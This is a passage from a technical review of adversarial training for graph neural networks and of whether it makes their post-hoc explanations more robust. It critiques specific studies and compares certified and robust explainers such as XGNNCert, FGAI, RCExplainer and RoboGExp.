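The remedy was to add a local budget, which limits the changes at each node. The attack sorts the proposed flips from most to least damaging and accepts each one unless it would exceed the total budget or the local budget of either endpoint. On most datasets, the local budget was half the node's number of edges. GPRGNN trained against this attack was still robust but continued to use the graph. The choice of perturbation set therefore determines what kind of model is being explained, and developers should report it as carefully as they report the architecture.

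### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can also look strong because the attack used to test it was designed for another model. Mujkanovic and colleagues selected seven of the 49 GNN defences they reviewed and designed attacks that used full knowledge of each one. Compared with standard attacks, these attacks reduced a summary measure of accuracy across attack budgets by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

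One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that filters out the changes made by the Nettack attack. Gradients through this filter are very unstable, which also protects the model from ordinary gradient attacks. The researchers planned their attack using a smoother approximation of the filter, then applied the resulting attack to the real model. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

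A defence that works by making gradients useless to an attacker probably makes them useless to a gradient-based explainer as well. Tsipras and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not make the gradients of image models useless, because following a robust model's gradients gradually turns an image into a recognisable example of another class. Gradients on graphs cannot be checked by eye in this way.

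None of the seven defences was adversarial training, so the study is not evidence that adversarial training fails. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out for three reasons. If an attacker had already altered the training graph, the method would train on perturbations of the altered graph and might reinforce the attack. Adapting such an attack to adversarial training would also require a lot of computation. Finally, the gains reported at the time came from additions such as self-training, a problem Gosch and colleagues later investigated.

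Sazonov, Lukyanov and Meleshin (2024), in *The Defender's Dilemma*, report that combining adversarial training with a defence against altered training data can make a model worse and, in extreme cases, useless even without an attack. One plausible reason is that a filter for suspicious edges also removes the edges that adversarial training adds.

Recent work has mostly made robustness tests stricter. *EvA* (2025) attacks GNNs with evolutionary search, which needs no gradients and so can find changes that gradient attacks miss. It also attacks adversarially trained models and evaluates them inductively, citing the false sense of robustness in the older setting. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that developers have still applied adversarial training mainly to particular datasets and types of GNN.

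*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* re-evaluated several widely used attacks under one procedure and found that differences in how researchers test them can produce inconsistent or overstated results. Two common faults are reusing a single data split and choosing the GNN's training settings to suit a particular attack. Comparisons of explanations can go wrong in the same way. If the developer tunes the adversarially trained model for the best explanation scores, the ordinary model needs equal tuning on the same splits before any difference can be attributed to adversarial training.

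## Whether adversarial training has improved explanations

Two studies have measured how adversarial training changes the post-hoc explanations of GNNs. Both report improvements, but these results are weaker than they first appear. Loveland and colleagues reported better explanations of molecules in a 2021 workshop poster. *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks* (Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, reports gains for nearly every defence it covers, including adversarial training.

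### Telling explosives from medicines

Loveland and colleagues trained GCNs to distinguish explosives from pharmaceuticals, using 2,926 molecules, of which 402 were explosives. No exact rule gives the correct explanation for this task, so they measured how much the explanations depended on what the model had learned. For each test molecule, they generated one explanation for the trained GCN and another for a GCN with the same architecture but random weights, then correlated the two. They treat a lower correlation as better because it suggests that the explanation reflects the model's training rather than the general structure of the data.

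Each GCN had two layers of 64 hidden units. The researchers trained ten models with each method, starting from different random weights, and compared each model with 50 random networks. They chose the perturbation budget on validation data and reported results on a separate test set.

| Training | Correlation, plain gradients | Correlation, GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial, input features perturbed | 0.41 | 0.47 |
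| Adversarial, hidden layer perturbed | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Only one of the four results with adversarial training is better than the corresponding result with ordinary training. According to the paper's text, adversarial training improved both explainers, but the table shows no change for GradCAM, so any gain there must have been too small to show after rounding.

Loveland and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves the model's learned representations. If that were right, GradCAM should have benefited too, because it computes its scores from those representations. The results better fit the narrower account described earlier, in which feature perturbations train the model on values between 0 and 1. This could change the input gradients without changing much else.

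Adversarial training lowered accuracy by at most 2%, from 99% for the ordinary models. This is a small drop, but 86% of the molecules are pharmaceuticals, so a model that always answered "pharmaceutical" would score 86%. A fall from 99% to 97% would also triple the number of errors. Loveland and colleagues do not report how well any of the models resisted attacks, so it is unclear whether adversarial training made them more robust.

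The experiment also lacks two useful controls. Models trained on random feature noise of the same size would show whether the worst-case search matters. A tuned penalty on large weights would give the ordinary models an equivalent of the adversarially trained models' tuned budget.

### What the correlation measures

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the comparison with a random network for image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether each explanation changed. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same explanation even when all the weights were random. Such a method cannot help anyone find a fault in the model, even if its pictures look convincing. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced similar pictures.

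Adebayo and colleagues designed this test to reject bad methods. If an explanation stays the same when the weights change completely, the method ignores what the model learned. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Plain gradients and GradCAM both passed on images, although Loveland and colleagues describe the two as often failing such checks. Loveland and colleagues also treat lower correlations as better, which turns a pass-or-fail test into a scale.

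An explainer that returned random numbers would easily beat 0.41 on that scale, because random numbers have an average correlation of zero with any explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a similar result for a measure of image similarity that Adebayo and colleagues used. They conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the model from the amount of noise in the explanation, and that nobody should use it to rank explainers. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomization test but much better on a test that involved covering the parts of each image that the explanations marked.

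Moderate noise alone could produce Loveland and colleagues' result. If an explanation's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with those from a random network, adding independent noise with half the variance of the explanation's scores to them lowers the correlation to $0.50/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.41$.

Noise is probably not the cause, because adversarial training tends to make the gradients of image models less noisy. But the researchers could have checked this by measuring how well the explanations from the ten models they had already trained agreed with one another. Added noise would lower this agreement, while it should rise if adversarial training had led the models to rely on the same chemical patterns.

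The random networks may also produce noisy explanations. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that explanations predicted a model's behaviour less well after the researchers randomized two or three of its layers. The paper suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. Noisier explanations would lower every correlation in the table, but they could not explain the difference between 0.50 and 0.41, because both kinds of trained model are compared with the same kind of random network.

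A high correlation can be misleading too, because an accurate explanation may closely resemble that of a random network. Binder and colleagues point out that if a network's lower layers do not respond to part of an image, that part stays irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. For GCNs, the graph itself creates a similar effect. Consider a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between its layers, which averages its node representations and passes the result to a classifier of any kind. The gradient with respect to the features of node $n$ is

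$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial X_n} = \frac{s_n}{N}\, W u, \qquad s_n = \sum_m \big(\hat{A}^2\big)_{mn},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes, $W$ is the product of the two layers' weights, and $u$ is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the average. The vector $Wu$ is the same for every node, so the nodes' relative importance depends only on $s_n$, which comes entirely from the graph.

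In nitrobenzene, $s_n$ is 1.17 for the nitrogen, 1.12 for C1, between 0.96 and 1.00 for the other carbons, and 0.85 for each oxygen. Every such model would therefore rank the nitrogen first and the oxygens last, even if it had learned only to count oxygen atoms. The correlation between a trained model and a random one would be exactly 1, although the gradients correctly describe how both models respond to small changes in their inputs.

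The ReLU in a real GCN breaks this pattern because it switches off different hidden units at different atoms. Part of the correlation of 0.50 may still come from the graph structure that the trained and random networks share, so the correlation is not clear evidence that gradients were unreliable for the ordinary models, or that they became more reliable when it fell to 0.41.

How the correlation is calculated also matters. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers of an image model, the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell almost to zero if they kept the signs of the scores, but the explanations stayed clearly similar if they used absolute values. Loveland and colleagues do not say which type of correlation they used or how they treated signs.

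### One chemist's judgement

Loveland and colleagues also asked a chemist to compare explanations of 50 molecules. For each molecule, the chemist saw each method's explanation, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the one that best matched chemical intuition. The chemist chose plain gradients from an adversarially trained model 84.6% of the time. The chemist noted that these explanations completely and compactly marked nitro groups, which are common in explosives, while the others were sparse and scattered.

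The percentage cannot come from 50 choices, since 42 out of 50 is 84% and 43 is 86%. It does match 33 out of 39, 22 out of 26, or 11 out of 13, so the chemist may have made no choice for some molecules. The preference is still unlikely to be luck. Even with only one alternative, a person guessing at random would pick the preferred method at least 11 times out of 13 only about 1% of the time.

This is the study's strongest result, but it concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the ordinary GCN only counted oxygen atoms, like the model in the earlier example, an explanation that marked scattered oxygens would be correct but unconvincing. If the adversarially trained GCN had learned to recognise nitro groups, its compact explanation would also be correct, and adversarial training would have improved the model. If it, too, only counted oxygens, its compact explanation would be more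 convincing than the ordinary GCN's but wrong.

The researchers could have distinguished these cases by replacing each nitro group with a different group that has the same number of oxygens and comparing how much each model's prediction changed. If a model only counts oxygens, its prediction would hardly change. Asking more chemists the same question would show how widely they share the preference, but not what the models base their predictions on.

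### No clear gain on the Bitcoin network

The second experiment used a network of 3,783 Bitcoin accounts, in which a GCN predicts whether an account holder is trustworthy. This dataset has known explanations, so Loveland and colleagues could measure precision, the share of what GNNExplainer marks that belongs to the known explanation. They explained the predictions for 50 accounts. On the validation data, precision varied slightly with the perturbation budget. They report that test results were similar whichever layer they perturbed, but give no figures.

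They hypothesize that adversarial training improves explanations only if it perturbs the component being explained. GNNExplainer searched for important edges, but the training perturbed features or hidden representations. The table gives the evidence for this hypothesis.

| What the training perturbed | Node explanations, molecules | Edge explanations, Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Lower correlation for plain gradients, no change for GradCAM | No clear gain |
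| Hidden layer | No gain for either explainer | No clear gain |
| Edges | Not tested | Not tested |

The hypothesis predicts that perturbing features will help node explanations and perturbing edges will help edge explanations. The first prediction holds for only one of the two explainers. Nobody has tested the second, since neither experiment perturbed edges directly. GradCAM also poses a difficulty for the hypothesis. It uses hidden features, so perturbing the hidden layers came close to targeting what it explains, but this had no effect.

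The two experiments also differ in the dataset, the task, the type of explainer and the measure of success, and any of these could account for the different results. Using the same explainers on both datasets would have made the comparison much more informative. Loveland and colleagues could have applied edge gradients to the Bitcoin network. They left GNNExplainer out of the molecular experiment because it needs modification for graph-level tasks, but its designers had already used it on MUTAG.

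GNNExplainer may be the reason explanations did not improve. A study by He and Mishne found that its masks often do little more than follow the sign of each edge's gradient. If adversarial training shrinks the gradients without reversing them, GNNExplainer will return nearly the same mask as before.

The hypothesis is still reasonable because, in the earlier one-layer example, edge attacks put direct pressure on the importance of particular edges and feature attacks did not. To test it properly, researchers would train models on one dataset with feature attacks, with edge attacks, and without adversarial training, then explain both features and edges for each model.

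### The 2025 benchmark

Lukyanov and colleagues tested six architectures: two-layer versions of the GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN, and three-layer versions of the GCN and GraphSAGE. They used three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two networks of Amazon products (Photo and Computers). They applied two defences that deal with suspicious edges before training, and five defences during training, including adversarial training.

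The adversarial training used the fast gradient sign method on node features, with a budget of 0.01. GNNExplainer then explained ten random nodes per dataset in each round. It ran without edge masks, so the main results concern only features.

The benchmark has four metrics, and the descriptions of two of them conflict with their formulas:

- **Fidelity.** The formula is the average difference between the model's output on the explanation and on the full graph, so lower should be better. The tables mark higher values as better.
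- **Sparsity.** The text describes it as the share of features left out, but the formula counts the share kept. The tables mark lower values as better, which agrees with the formula.
- **Stability.** This is the Euclidean distance between the masks before and after a small random change to the graph, so lower is better.
- **Consistency.** This is the cosine similarity between masks from repeated runs, so higher is better.

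Whether a high fidelity score is good or bad matters, because under the printed formula adversarial training would have made most explanations much worse. The reported values make more sense as agreement between the two outputs than as a difference. With SubgraphX, fidelity was exactly 1.000 for every defence and for the undefended model. If fidelity were a difference, keeping only the explanation would have completely reversed every prediction, which is implausible.

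The next table reads fidelity as agreement and compares adversarial training (AT) with no defence.

| Graphs and GNN layers | Fidelity, no defence | Fidelity, AT | Share kept, no defence | Share kept, AT | Mask distance, no defence | Mask distance, AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, 2 layers | 0.846 | 0.998 | 0.347 | 0.010 | 1.504 | 0.257 |
| Citation, 3 layers | 0.760 | 0.995 | 0.350 | 0.007 | 1.607 | 0.229 |
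| Amazon, 2 layers | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.798 | 0.355 | 2.227 | 0.622 |
| Amazon, 3 layers | 0.925 | 0.843 | 0.574 | 0.241 | 2.436 | 0.713 |

On these figures, adversarial training made explanations smaller and more stable in every case, and improved fidelity in all but one case. Consistency was already at least 0.990 without a defence, so it could improve very little.

The benchmark's text singles out adversarial training as harmful to stability and suggests that training on attacked examples creates a complicated boundary between classes. But with adversarial training, the distance between masks was three to seven times smaller than with no defence. The claim fits only a comparison with the other defences on the citation networks, where adversarial training had the second-worst stability of the seven defences with both two and three layers. On the Amazon networks, it had the third-best stability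 with two layers and the second-best with three.

Lukyanov and colleagues also tested SubgraphX on Cora, using two GCNs and five nodes in each of five rounds. Adversarial training raised consistency from 0.799 to 0.996, the highest of any defence, and reduced the distance between masks from 3.340 to 2.068. SubgraphX searches at random, so agreement between its runs has more room to improve. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small.

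### Are the gains real?

Much of the stability gain may come from smaller masks. The distance between masks is not scaled by their size, so two small masks are usually closer together than two large ones. If a mask's entries are similar in size, its length grows with the square root of the number of entries kept. On the citation networks with two layers, the share kept fell from 0.347 to 0.010, which would make the mask $\sqrt{34.7} \approx 5.9$ times shorter. The distance between masks also fell by a factor of 5.9, so relative to mask size, the explanation changed about as much as before.

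| Graphs and GNN layers | Fall expected from mask size alone | Actual fall in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Citation, 2 layers | 5.9 times | 5.9 times |
| Citation, 3 layers | 7.1 times | 7.0 times |
| Amazon, 2 layers | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Amazon, 3 layers | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Cora with SubgraphX | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

This calculation is rough because it uses averages over several datasets and architectures, but it suggests that mask size could account for all of the gain on the citation networks and most of the gain with SubgraphX. About half of the reduction on the Amazon networks remains unexplained, and those results are the benchmark's best evidence that adversarial training makes explanations more stable.

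A smaller mask may not give the reader a shorter explanation. Most of Cora's features are zero, so a mask that keeps 1% of the entries may still include many of the words that occur in a paper, which would also help explain the high fidelity.

The similarity between the defences' results is more worrying. On the citation networks, all seven defences reduced the share kept from 0.347 to between 0.007 and 0.020 in two-layer models. In three-layer models, all seven had a fidelity of 0.995 and the same standard deviation. Yet the defences work very differently. One deletes edges between dissimilar papers before training, another rounds the features to a few levels, and adversarial training changes the examples the model learns from. Lukyanov and colleagues suggest that the defences all act like regularization, meaning constraints that keep a model simple.

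Regularization could explain the improvement, but the undefended models may also have differed from the defended ones in some unintended way, such as in the software that trained them. Training a model with the adversarial code but a budget of zero would test this. If its explanations resembled those of the defended models, adversarial training would not be the cause of the improvement.

A model that gave every node the same label could also have small, stable masks and perfect fidelity. The benchmark does not report accuracy for each defence, but another study from the same group makes this unlikely for adversarial training. *Framework GNN-AID* (Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy et al., 2025) reports 88% accuracy on Cora with adversarial training and 90% without it. Under a projected gradient descent attack on the test data, accuracy was 78% with adversarial training and 57% without it. Adversarial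 training can therefore make these GNNs more robust with little loss of accuracy, although the two studies may have used different settings.

The stability test randomly changed up to 5% of the features and removed up to 5% of the nodes, but did not attack the explanation. Lukyanov and colleagues do not mention excluding nodes whose predicted label changed. If they kept those nodes, a robust model's explanations would look more stable partly because its predictions changed less often. More stable predictions are a real benefit, but they do not show that explanations stay the same when predictions do.

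The defence results are also averages over architectures, which differed greatly in stability. On the Amazon networks, the average distance between masks was 1.469 for the GIN and 0.481 for the two-layer GraphSAGE model. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training makes some architectures much more robust than others, so its effect on explanations may vary too. The benchmark would be more useful with separate results for each combination of architecture and defence.

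### The missing attack study

Literature searches have found no study that attacks the explanations of an adversarially trained GNN. Such an attack would be the most direct test of whether adversarial training protects explanations.

Neither of the two 2024 papers that attacked explanations tested adversarial training. Li, Geisler and colleagues attacked only ordinary GCNs. Li, Pang and colleagues tried two defences, neither of which changed how the model was trained. The first was to look for structural differences between the original and altered graphs, but these graphs were always more than 95% similar. The second was to let the attacker only query the explainer, but the generic-loss attack described earlier partly overcame this restriction. A 2026 overview of work that combines explanations and robustness, by Zhang, Khan and colleagues, covers joint attacks, certified explanations and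 explanations designed to survive structural changes. It does not mention any attempt to protect explanations through adversarial training.

Adversarial training could even help an attacker. A robust model keeps its prediction under more changes to the graph, so an attacker who must preserve the prediction has more altered graphs to choose from. This effect may be small. When Li, Pang and colleagues attacked ordinary GCNs, at most 4.2% of the altered graphs on MUTAG and 7.7% on OGBN-Products changed the prediction, so the requirement to preserve it excluded few graphs.

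The attack must also be strong enough against both standard and adversarially trained models. Li, Geisler and colleagues usually ran GXAttack for 100 steps. In one test, running it for 300 steps increased the drop in explanation accuracy from 0.269 to 0.364. If the attack needs more steps on an adversarially trained model, stopping it early would make that model's explanations look more robust than they are.

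As in the benchmark, comparisons need to account for explanation size. Li, Pang and colleagues found that their attacks replaced a larger share of the marked edges when the explanation was smaller. Researchers should therefore compare the two models using explanations with the same number of edges and, for each model, subtract the changes that random flips and repeated runs produce.

The last step would be to run the deletion test described earlier on the attacked graphs. If the attack replaced fewer marked edges on the adversarially trained model, and deleting the originally marked edges still lowered its prediction, the explanation would have stayed the same because the model still relied on those edges. If deleting them made no difference, the model might be ignoring the graph, as some of the models that Gosch and colleagues trained did, and a stable explanation would be worthless.

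## Other ways to make explanations robust

Adversarial training changes what a model relies on, so it affects explanations only indirectly. Several other methods target the explanation itself. Some replace the explainer, while others require new training or a different architecture. A few are supported by proofs, but most only by experiments.

### Certifying an explanation by vote

XGNNCert, from *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, is a defence for graph classification. It guarantees that the predicted label and at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ marked edges survive any attack that flips up to $M$ edges. The largest such $M$ that the method can prove is the certified perturbation size. The method works by voting:

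1. Number the nodes, and use a hash function to assign every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups. The group depends only on the node numbers, so an attacker cannot change it by altering edges.
2. Build $T$ hybrid subgraphs. Hybrid subgraph $i$ contains the graph's real edges from group $i$. It also contains every pair of nodes from a random 30% of the other groups, joined by an edge whether or not the real graph connects them.
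3. Run the GNN on each hybrid subgraph and take the most common label.
4. Run the explainer on each hybrid subgraph that received this label. An edge gets one vote each time its score is in the top 30%.
5. Return the $k$ real edges with the most votes.

Flipping an edge alters only the hybrid subgraph of its own group, so an attacker who flips $M$ edges can alter at most $M$ hybrid subgraphs. Each altered subgraph can change any vote count by at most one.

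Suppose that $T = 70$, and that 55 hybrid subgraphs of nitrobenzene get the label "mutagenic" while 15 get the other label. An attacker would have to alter 20 of the 55 to produce a tie, so the label is safe against 19 flips. Suppose also that the two N–O bonds get 16 and 15 votes, the C1–N bond gets 8, and the strongest unbonded pair gets 6. The C1–N bond and the unbonded pair are the N–O bonds' closest rivals. The unbonded pair counts as a rival because an attacker can add a bond there.

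To push either N–O bond out of the top two, C1–N must overtake the one with 15 votes. After three flips the worst case is 12 votes against 11, so both bonds stay. To push out both, the unbonded pair must also overtake the bond with 16 votes. After four flips the worst case is 12 against 10, so at least one bond stays. In general, ignoring ties, the condition is

$$n_l - n_h > 2M,$$

where $n_l$ is the vote count of the marked edge ranked $\lambda$-th, and $n_h$ is that of the rival ranked $(k - \lambda + 1)$-th.

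The proof assumes that the attacker leaves the marked edges in the graph. It also requires the explainer to give the same output for the same subgraph, which rules out GNNExplainer when its starting weights are randomized on each run.

The table shows results for a GCN explained by PGExplainer with 70 groups and no attack. Explanation accuracy is the share of returned edges that belong to the known answer. The last column is a rough estimate of the accuracy of randomly chosen edges, calculated from average graph sizes and not taken from the paper.

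| Dataset | Label accuracy, GCN | Label accuracy, XGNNCert | Explanation accuracy, PGExplainer | Explanation accuracy, XGNNCert | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.39 |
| Diamond | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.36 |
| Wheel | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.57 |
| Benzene | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.27 |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.22 |

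XGNNCert reduces accuracy only slightly on the House and Diamond graphs, but on the Wheel graphs its explanations are about as accurate as random edges. The paper's main certified result is for House, where at least two marked edges survive an average of 6.2 arbitrary flips, a large number for graphs with about 16 edges. The guaranteed overlap is small, though, since two random sets of six edges from 16 would share 2.25 on average.

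Explaining one graph takes 70 runs of the explainer, although they can run in parallel. The memory needed for the extra pairs also grows with the square of the number of nodes. By the paper's formula, a graph with 1,000 nodes would need about 21 million extra edges across the hybrid subgraphs.

### Why a certified explanation need not be faithful

The theorem compares vote counts without testing whether the marked edges matter to the model, so an explainer that ignored the GNN could still have a large certified size. The paper calls the surviving edges correct, but this holds only if the original explanation was correct.

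The explanation also describes a new model, the vote over 70 hybrid subgraphs, which makes little use of the graph's edges. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, so at most nine hybrid subgraphs contain a real bond from their own group. The other 61 would be the same if the atoms had no bonds. The nine can decide the label only if the other 61 are almost evenly split, so on small graphs the method must get most of its label accuracy from node features and the number of nodes.

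The votes for edges have the same weakness. With these settings, each pair of atoms appears in about 22 hybrid subgraphs, and it would appear in 21 of them even if the atoms were not bonded. The votes therefore mostly measure how important a bond between two atoms would look among other bonds chosen at random.

The certificate also depends on these extra pairs. Without them, each edge would appear in only one hybrid subgraph and could get at most one vote, so no gap could exceed $2M$. In experiments without the extra pairs, the certified size was zero and explanation accuracy on House fell to 0.053. So the stability comes largely from limiting the influence of the real edges, much as some adversarially trained models became robust by ignoring them. An evaluator can check for this by deleting all the edges from the test graphs and measuring how many labels change.

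### Training for stable attention

In graph attention networks (GATs) and graph transformers, each node learns how much weight to give each neighbour. People often read these attention weights as an explanation. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, propose a training method, FGAI, that aims to make them stable. Let $w$ be the attention weights of an ordinary trained model, $\tilde{w}$ the new weights, and $y(w)$ the prediction that results from $w$. The objective is

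$$\min_{\tilde{w}}\; D\big(y(\tilde{w}), y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_k(w, \tilde{w}) + \lambda_2 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le R} D\big(y(\tilde{w}), y(\tilde{w}+\delta)\big) + \lambda_3 \max_{\lVert\rho\rVert \le R} \mathcal{L}_k(\tilde{w}, \tilde{w}+\rho),$$

averaged over nodes. $D$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ measures how far two sets of attention weights differ on their top $k$ entries. The terms have these purposes:

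- **Similar predictions.** The term without a $\lambda$ keeps the predictions close to those of the ordinary model.
- **Similar explanations.** The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the top attention weights close to the ordinary model's.
- **Stable predictions.** The $\lambda_2$ term penalises predictions that change when the attention weights do.
- **Stable explanations.** The $\lambda_3$ term is meant to keep the top entries the same when the attention weights change.

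Unlike FGAI, ordinary adversarial training has no terms about explanations. It also perturbs the input, whereas FGAI perturbs the attention weights directly. The rationale is that any change to the graph must eventually affect these weights.

However, the $\lambda_3$ term cannot work as printed. The overlap between two top-$k$ lists is not differentiable, so Hu and colleagues replaced it with the average absolute difference between the entries. But the two sets of weights in this term always differ by exactly $\rho$, whatever $\tilde{w}$ is, so the term provides no gradient for improving $\tilde{w}$. Consistent with this, removing the term in their ablation on the Amazon Photo network changed the stability of attention by 3% or less in all three architectures. The graph transformer's F1 score fell from 0.848 to 0.778, but this may reflect variation between runs or code that differs from the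 formula.

To test stability, Hu and colleagues added 20 new nodes and 20 random edges, and chose the new nodes' features to disrupt the model. The table gives results for Amazon Photo. Attention distance is how much the attention weights change under the attack, in units of $10^{-7}$, so lower is better. GATv2 is a revised version of the GAT.

| Training | GAT, F1 after attack | GAT, attention distance | GATv2, F1 after attack | GATv2, attention distance | Transformer, F1 after attack | Transformer, attention distance |
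|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.236 | 6.67 | 0.366 | 8.77 | 0.812 | 2.23 |
| Adversarial | 0.823 | 1.46 | 0.875 | 1.43 | 0.537 | 2.13 |
| FGAI | 0.864 | 1.38 | 0.825 | 1.37 | 0.874 | 1.61 |

After the attack, FGAI had a higher F1 score than adversarial training in 13 of the 14 combinations of architecture and dataset. Its attention distance was lower in nine, higher in four and tied in one. Adversarial training had a lower attention distance than ordinary training in 12 of the 14, which is further evidence that adversarial training can stabilise explanations, in this case attention rather than the output of post-hoc explainers.

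The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the ordinary GAT's F1 score fell from 0.821 to 0.236, so most of its predictions probably changed. As in the 2025 benchmark, more stable predictions may account for part of the gain in explanation stability. Second, the adversarially trained transformer had an F1 score of only 0.499 before any attack, compared with 0.850 for ordinary training, so its settings were probably unsuitable.

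Stable attention may still be a poor explanation. If all of a node's neighbours have the same features, the attention weights have no effect on what the node receives, however unequal they are. Hu and colleagues therefore tested the attention rankings by deleting edges in order. For the attacked GAT on Amazon Photo, deleting the highest-ranked edges first reduced accuracy about six times as fast as deleting the lowest-ranked first. With adversarial training the ratio was about three, so both rankings contain information about what the model uses.

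FGAI took 60 seconds to train on this network, compared with 50 for adversarial training and 30 for ordinary training. It applies only to models with attention.

### Robust explainers for a fixed model

RCExplainer does not change the GNN, so a bank or laboratory can use it to explain a model that it cannot retrain. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues designed it to explain each graph by a rule that the model applies to many graphs, so that noise in one graph has less influence (*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, 2021). It was the most consistent explainer between runs in the benchmark by Kosan and colleagues.

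Bajaj and colleagues' method uses the fact that a classifier built from ReLU units divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries. They work in the space of graph representations after the last message-passing layer. They sample some of the boundaries, then greedily choose a set that encloses many training graphs with one predicted label and as few with other labels as possible. A small network like PGExplainer's then scores each edge. Training favors explanations that stay inside the region and whose removal moves the rest of the graph outside it.

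For a single boundary, let $\mathcal{B}$ be positive on one side and negative on the other. Suppose nitrobenzene has $\mathcal{B} = 2$ and the nitro group alone has $\mathcal{B} = 1$. Both are on the same side, and the loss for the explanation is $\sigma(-2 \times 1) \approx 0.12$. If the remainder, which is the molecule without the nitro group, has $\mathcal{B} = -1$, its loss is also $\sigma(2 \times -1) \approx 0.12$. If the remainder had $\mathcal{B} = 1$ instead, its loss would be $\sigma(2 \times 1) \approx 0.88$.

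In the noise test, Bajaj and colleagues altered features and edges at random and kept only the graphs whose prediction did not change. They then measured how well the new edge scores recovered the original top eight edges. RCExplainer did best on all three datasets, although PGExplainer came close on Mutagenicity. A version of RCExplainer without the shared boundaries did clearly worse on the other two datasets, which suggests that the boundaries improve stability. RCExplainer also had the best Fid+ at every explanation size tested, so its stability did not come from producing explanations unrelated to the model's predictions. The noise test did not include deliberate attacks.

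Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, aim for a guarantee. Their robust witness is a subgraph that meets three conditions:

- The model gives the same label when it sees only the witness.
- The label changes when someone deletes the witness.
- Both of these remain true after any $k$ edge flips outside the witness.

This differs from XGNNCert's guarantee. A witness remains a valid explanation after an attack, but rerunning the explainer may produce a different one.

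Their algorithm, RoboGExp, searches for the flips most likely to change the label and adds those pairs to the witness, which by definition the attacker cannot alter. It repeats this until the witness passes its check. The witness may therefore include edges that protect against attack but that the original prediction did not depend on. In the extreme case, the algorithm returns the whole graph, which is perfectly robust because there are no pairs left to flip.

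Qiu and colleagues prove that checking a witness is NP-hard in general. For APPNP, they give a fast check for the case where the flips at each node are also limited. This check confirms that no allowed attack changes the label of the full graph. In their proof, they wrongly infer from this that deleting the witness would still change the label after the attack. Suppose a paper gets the label "physics" because of a single citation to a physics paper, and that citation is the witness. If an attacker adds a second physics citation, the full graph keeps its label, but deleting the witness no longer changes it.

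They tested the method on 20 papers from CiteSeer, with 20 disturbances that mostly deleted edges. The next table compares it with two explainers that search for counterfactual edges without a robustness condition. The edit distance between explanations before and after the disturbance ranges from 0 to 1.

| Explainer | Edit distance | Fid+ | Fid− | Size of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGExp | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 66 |
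| CF² | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 132 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 78 |

RoboGExp's explanations were smaller as well as more stable, so their size does not explain their better fidelity. But these experiments used a GCN, for which the fast check has not been proven, and there were too many sets of 20 flips to try them all. A true witness would also have a Fid+ of 1 and a Fid− of 0. RoboGExp's explanations fell short of these scores, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to nodes that have no useful witness.

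*V-InFoR* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) addresses graphs that are already corrupted when the explainer receives them. It distinguishes minor corruption, which leaves the predicted label unchanged, from severe corruption, which changes it. According to the paper, earlier explainers fail because they use raw features or learned representations, both of which noisy edges easily corrupt. *V-InFoR* reports better explanations on corrupted artificial and real graphs.

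V-InFoR did much worse against a later attack. In the XGNNCert experiments, an attacker used the method of Li, Pang and colleagues to change two edges that the explanation had not marked. After the attack, between 48% and 84% of V-InFoR's marked edges had been replaced on five datasets, compared with at most 7.4% for XGNNCert. It is unclear how much of this the attack caused, because there is no measurement of how much V-InFoR varies between runs on an unchanged graph. The XGNNCert paper also calls RCExplainer ineffective against this attack, but the results it cites cover only V-InFoR.

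### Explanations built into the computation

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, change the architecture so that the explanation follows from the model's own arithmetic. They replace the usual layers inside a GIN with B-cos transforms. For an input $\mathbf{x}$ and a weight vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ of length 1, the output is

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,|\cos(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})|^{B}\,\text{sign}(\cos(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})) = |\cos(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})|^{B-1}\;\hat{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{x}.$$

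With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear layer. A larger $B$ suppresses the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training favours weights that resemble the patterns the model needs to detect.

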